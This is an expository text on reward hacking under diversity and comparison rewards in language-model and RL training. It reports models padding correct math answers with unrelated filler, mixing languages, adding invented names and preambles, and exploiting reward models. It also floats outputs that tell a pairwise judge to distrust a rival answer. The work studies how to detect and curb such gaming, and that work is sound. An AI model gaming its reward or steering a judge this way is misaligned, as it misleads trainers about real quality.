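A policy can raise a relative reward without producing better outputs. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which training exploits a gap between what a reward measures and what the trainer wants. When the reward is a comparison, the gap can lie in how differences are measured, where they come from, or how the competing outputs are treated.

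### Filler that makes answers look different

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, using DQO, which rewards a group of responses for the determinant of its similarity matrix. A checker scored only the final answer, but the diversity term used an embedding of the whole response, so the model learned to solve each question and then keep writing. In one example, it correctly worked out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then went on to an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of $5^1+5^2+\dots+5^{2005}$.

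The filler raises the reward because it changes the embedding without changing the final answer. In a group of four identical solutions, each contributes $\log(5/4)=0.22$ to the diversity term. If different filler makes the four embeddings unrelated, each solution contributes $\log 2=0.69$, and all four still count as correct.

The team first tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model then produced filler that resembled the prompt. For example, after correctly adding up the hours of Bobby's lunch breaks, it made up a second problem about walking Bobby's dog.

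Replacing the checker with a reward model that scores the whole response removed the padding. But a reward model is less reliable than an exact checker, and Chen and colleagues list the need for a reward model as a limitation. An overly strong diversity term can also still reduce quality. Too small an identity matrix lowered quality here, as it did on the instruction-following task described earlier. At twice the usual diversity weight, quality fell from 76.7 to 63.5.

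Another option is to measure difference on only part of the response. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried computing DIVER, their bonus for unusual wording or equations, on only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens. Using complete responses gave the best results, but they were testing how much text the bonus should cover, not how to stop padding. Cutting each response at its final answer would target padding more precisely, but the model could then put the padding before the answer.

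### Tricks with length, language and names

DIVER's bonus also encouraged long responses. When Hu and colleagues gave it to all responses, or only to wrong ones, responses became much longer and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty controlled the length, but accuracy stayed poor. The model could still get the bonus for unusual wrong answers.

A model can also make its answers look different by switching languages. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that trains a model to answer each prompt in six numbered roles and rewards each answer for its distance from the nearest of the others. Without a penalty for using the wrong language, some models mixed languages and their answers got worse. An embedding model can place a translation far from the original, so mixing languages probably raised the measured distance without adding ideas. One model, GLM-4-9B, mixed languages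 so badly that the team raised the penalty at least a hundredfold. MoDA also penalises formatting errors and answers that mention their role, since a role number distinguishes an answer without changing its content.

In story writing, a model can increase a reward for unusual names by adding more of them. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos base this reward on how many of the other stories in a group share each name. Suppose a story has two names, and both appear in all the other stories. In the simplest version of the formula, the story earns 0. Adding 18 invented names reduces the average overlap to 0.1 and raises the reward to 0.9.

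To limit this, the trainers cap the formula's divisor at the number of names in a typical story. With a cap of five, the padded story earns 0.6. A story without names gets the group's average score, so leaving names out gives no advantage either. The trainers also had to discourage stories from becoming too short, the opposite of the problem with DIVER.

### Randomness that never becomes familiar

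Randomness can keep an exploration bonus from shrinking by continually producing observations that the agent hasn't seen. The standard example is the *noisy TV problem*, the case mentioned earlier of an agent stuck in front of a television showing static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains this as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with experience, while *aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that experience can't remove.

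The number of possible patterns determines how long the novelty lasts. Ten black-or-white pixels can form only 1,024 patterns, so a count of the patterns seen eventually includes them all. A hundred pixels can form about $10^{30}$, so almost every screen is new.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put a noisy TV in one room of a grid world. An agent with a random network distillation bonus spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a specified goal. Success rates hardly reflected the distraction, falling by about 11% for the agent with the bonus and 8% for the goal-trained agent. Coverage was misleading because the TV's random values counted as part of the state. The agent with the bonus covered 91% of the resulting 371 states, compared with 36% for the goal-trained agent.

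An agent may also be able to produce the noise itself. *CIG* (2026) tests agents in environments where an action that is useless for the task, such as dropping an object, randomly redraws part of the image. In a maze version, the agent can recolour the walls any number of times without moving.

One remedy is to base novelty on something the noise doesn't affect, such as the agent's position. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) allows a comparison between an agent whose bonus depends on its position and one whose bonus depends on the pixels, in a 30-by-30 grid whose right half shows random pixels. Using position requires knowing in advance that the pixels don't matter. A position-based bonus can also fail for other reasons, as it did in Henaff and colleagues' tests when the map changed between episodes.

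Another remedy, which both *Beyond Noisy-TVs* and *Curiosity-Critic* pursue, is to reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. Suppose each pixel of static is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is always 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25. For a door that the agent can learn to predict, the error might fall from 0.25 to 0.05. A reward for error is then higher for the static, while a reward for improvement totals 0.20 for the door and zero for the static. But an agent may need many visits to distinguish real improvement from chance fluctuations in the error.

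### Why keeping a display on beats inspecting

A bonus can favour useless variety even when there are only a few possible observations. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* for a machine with a display and an alarm. The alarm will either go off once, at a time the agent doesn't know, or never go off. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever go off but turns the display off, or it can keep the display on and see digits and colours that change by a random rule it already knows. It can observe the alarm in both cases.

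Every observation has one of four labels, and the bonus for a label that has appeared $N$ times is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. After inspection, nearly every observation has the same label, so 10,000 observations earn about 200 in total. With the display on, a policy that always presses the same button produces one label half the time and two others a quarter of the time each, so 10,000 observations earn about 340. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any scoring period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection.

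Inspection is still the more informative choice. An agent that inspects can imitate the display by flipping coins, so turning the display off loses no information about the machine. An agent that skips inspection can't make up for it by waiting, because however long the silence lasts, an alarm could still come later or never come.

Rewards for surprising observations fail in the same way, and so do some rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs. A reward for the total information gained about which world is real avoids this failure if the agent starts with a finite list of possible worlds, each with a positive probability, and if later gains count as much as earlier ones. Few trainers have such a list.

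These results are proofs about the best policies under each reward, not experiments with trained agents. The display is the better choice under the count bonus only over a finite period. Over an infinite period, every policy earns an infinite total bonus and an average of zero per step, so the bonus can't be used to rank policies.

A language model can produce endless variety by sampling random text. In the DQO runs, the model exploited both this and the embedding by adding extra questions. Song and colleagues remove one such source of variety by masking final answers, which stops training from directly reinforcing an arbitrary change to the final number.

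### Sabotage and restraint

When pay depends on rank, a worker can gain from a rival's setback as well as from working harder. The economist Edward Lazear argued in 1989 that firms can reduce the temptation to sabotage colleagues by narrowing the pay gap between winners and losers. Workers may also hold back together, since nobody's rank suffers if everyone slows down. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) found workers holding back on a British fruit farm. The farm at first paid pickers less per kilo when the group's average productivity was higher, so each fast picker reduced the others' pay. When it switched to a rate that didn't depend on colleagues' output, the average picker's productivity rose by at least 50%. Under the old scheme, pickers held back more when working beside friends, but only where they could watch one another, which suggests that altruism alone doesn't explain their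 behavior.

An independent rollout can't directly damage another's text or hold back on the condition that the others do the same. Training can still favour outputs that lower their groupmates' scores, as GRPO does. Copies of one policy can also coordinate without communicating, because each update changes all of them. In the collapse under majority-vote rewards, for example, every rollout gives the same fixed answer.

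The choice of update can have an effect similar to restraint. When an output beats one more groupmate, it gains a win and the groupmate loses one. If the update weights groupmates' rewards by $\alpha$, the output's net credit is $1-\alpha$. As Gao and colleagues show, GRPO's $\alpha$ is negative, which makes this credit $K/(K-1)$ in a group of $K$ outputs, or 1.14 in a group of eight. The true gradient of the mean reward has $\alpha=1$, so the credit is zero, as it is for a picker who cares about colleagues' pay as much as their own. Team-GRPO, which uses this gradient, would therefore learn nothing from win rates alone, although it is the right correction for a diversity bonus.

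If a judge reads two outputs together, independent rollouts could still sabotage each other in a limited way. An output could include text telling the judge to distrust the other answer, even if it was generated without access to that answer. Scoring outputs separately would prevent this but give up the benefits of direct comparison.

Agents that share files, tools or a game have more ways to interfere with one another. For example, they could delete a rival's work or withhold information it needs. Restraint that depends on what others do also requires agents to observe one another and usually to meet repeatedly, as the fruit pickers did.

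MoDA's numbered roles let copies of a model divide up the possible answers without interacting, but the evidence that this matters is weak. After two passes through the training data, the average distance between answers was 0.257 with six roles and 0.239 with one.

### What a quality gate stops

*Forty Shades of Blue* directly tests a quality gate, under which only answers that reach a threshold score earn the diversity reward during training. To set the threshold for each prompt, the team scores five answers from the starting model before training. The threshold is the lowest of the five scores plus a fraction of the difference between the highest score and the average. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is $2+0.5\times(8-5)=3.5$.

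The team used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare the gate with simply adding quality and diversity. The table shows average accuracy on seven general benchmarks and the average distance between answers to open-ended prompts. Unrelated texts have a distance of about 1.

| Reward | Accuracy without a role | Accuracy with roles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.13 |
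| Added, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.20 |
| Added, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.98 |
| Added, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.97 |
| Gated, diversity weight 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.26 |

Adding the scores at the two higher weights produced answers to the same prompt that had almost nothing in common. The gate prevented this at a weight of 100. The failure hardly appeared when the team tested the models without a role, so a trainer who ran only the usual benchmarks could have missed it.

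A gate sets a minimum quality, but above that minimum a large diversity weight can still outweigh further improvements in quality. In a longer run with the model's reasoning mode on, the average distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.26 to 0.80, while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

The gate also inherits the faults of the model that measures quality. MoDA's reward model favours long answers, and GLM-4-9B learned to add preambles such as "As a model...". Removing the preambles raised its NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the untrained model's 4.14. The length penalty didn't prevent the preambles because it treats all prompts alike and starts only at 512 tokens.

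DIVER uses a simpler gate that gives the bonus only to correct answers. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, answers grew longer and accuracy fell when wrong answers could also receive the bonus, and the gate prevented both.

DIVER also presents a theorem that the bonus leaves the best policies unchanged even without the gate. The theorem relies on rewarding changes in some quantity so that the rewards cancel out over a whole episode, which works only if the quantity has a fixed value at the end. In DIVER, the rewards add up to the discounted diversity of the finished response, so they are an ordinary bonus that can change which policy is best.

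Unlike the theorem, the gate prevents diversity from making a wrong answer worth more than a right one, because a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. But the gate doesn't test how right answers differ, and the padded DQO solutions would all have passed it.

### Clipping and multiplying

Hu and colleagues also cap the bonus and reduce its weight during training. This limits the extra reward for a response, but not always the bonus's effect on the update. When all the answers in a group are right, only the bonus separates them. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the bonus's weight, as with the shaping rewards discussed earlier, so a small difference in wording can produce a full-sized advantage. The cap helps in such a group only if several responses reach it and tie. The comparison of right and wrong answers didn't vary the cap, so it doesn't show how much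 the cap contributes.

Multiplying quality by diversity denies worthless outputs a reward for being unusual. It can also limit how much the model exploits the quality score itself. He et al. trained an image model to draw legible text or to arrange objects correctly. Ordinary GRPO improved both scores but produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. The table compares the score used in training with the score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that the training didn't use.

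| Training | Text score | HPSv3 | Object score | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| GARDO without diversity | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO's diversity term, which favours good images that differ from the rest of their group, improved HPSv3 on both tasks without lowering the trained score. This may be because the term gives less credit when many images share the same flaw. It can't replace a check on quality, because an unusual image with an undeservedly high trained score still benefits.

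GARDO's other changes supply such a check, and they account for most of the recovery from GRPO. One of them compares images within the batch. For each image, it takes the win rate on the trained score and subtracts the average win rate on two other scoring models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text but only 40% and 50% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.5. Only the most suspicious images, about a tenth of the batch, receive a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The method still fails if all three scores have the same fault.

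### Measuring with a different instrument

A trainer can detect gaming by evaluating the model with a measure the reward didn't use. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos kept lexical and embedding measures out of their reward for this reason. Their training still improved embedding distance, which is better evidence of variety than an improvement in the labels they rewarded.

*Forty Shades of Blue* also uses a separate classifier trained to judge whether two answers are conceptually distinct. On open-ended prompts, the Qwen model's embedding distance rose from 0.13 to 0.48 and its classifier score rose from 0.40 to 0.47. But for a Llama model proposing scientific hypotheses, embedding distance rose from 0.21 to 0.32 while the classifier score fell from 0.47 to 0.41. The two measures also moved in opposite directions for GLM-4-9B on NoveltyBench. In these cases, some of the added distance may not reflect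 new ideas.

A second measure helps only if it can detect the exploit. Chen and colleagues asked people to compare the diversity of responses from DQO and from ordinary training on 18 prompts. Average ratings favoured DQO on 17 prompts and were tied on the other. This shows that people could see the variety, but people asked only about diversity might also favour responses padded with random text.

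Evaluations of DIVER also depend on what is measured. A language-model judge ranked DIVER's solutions first in 76.4% of comparisons, based on completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency. Lee and colleagues counted the approaches in correct solutions and found less variety after DIVER training than before. Both findings can be right, because a model can write better solutions while using fewer methods.

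A measure is also less independent if it influences training indirectly. He et al. list five image scores as unseen, but GARDO uses two of those scoring models to determine which images to penalise. It doesn't use HPSv3 for this, so HPSv3 provides a fairer test.
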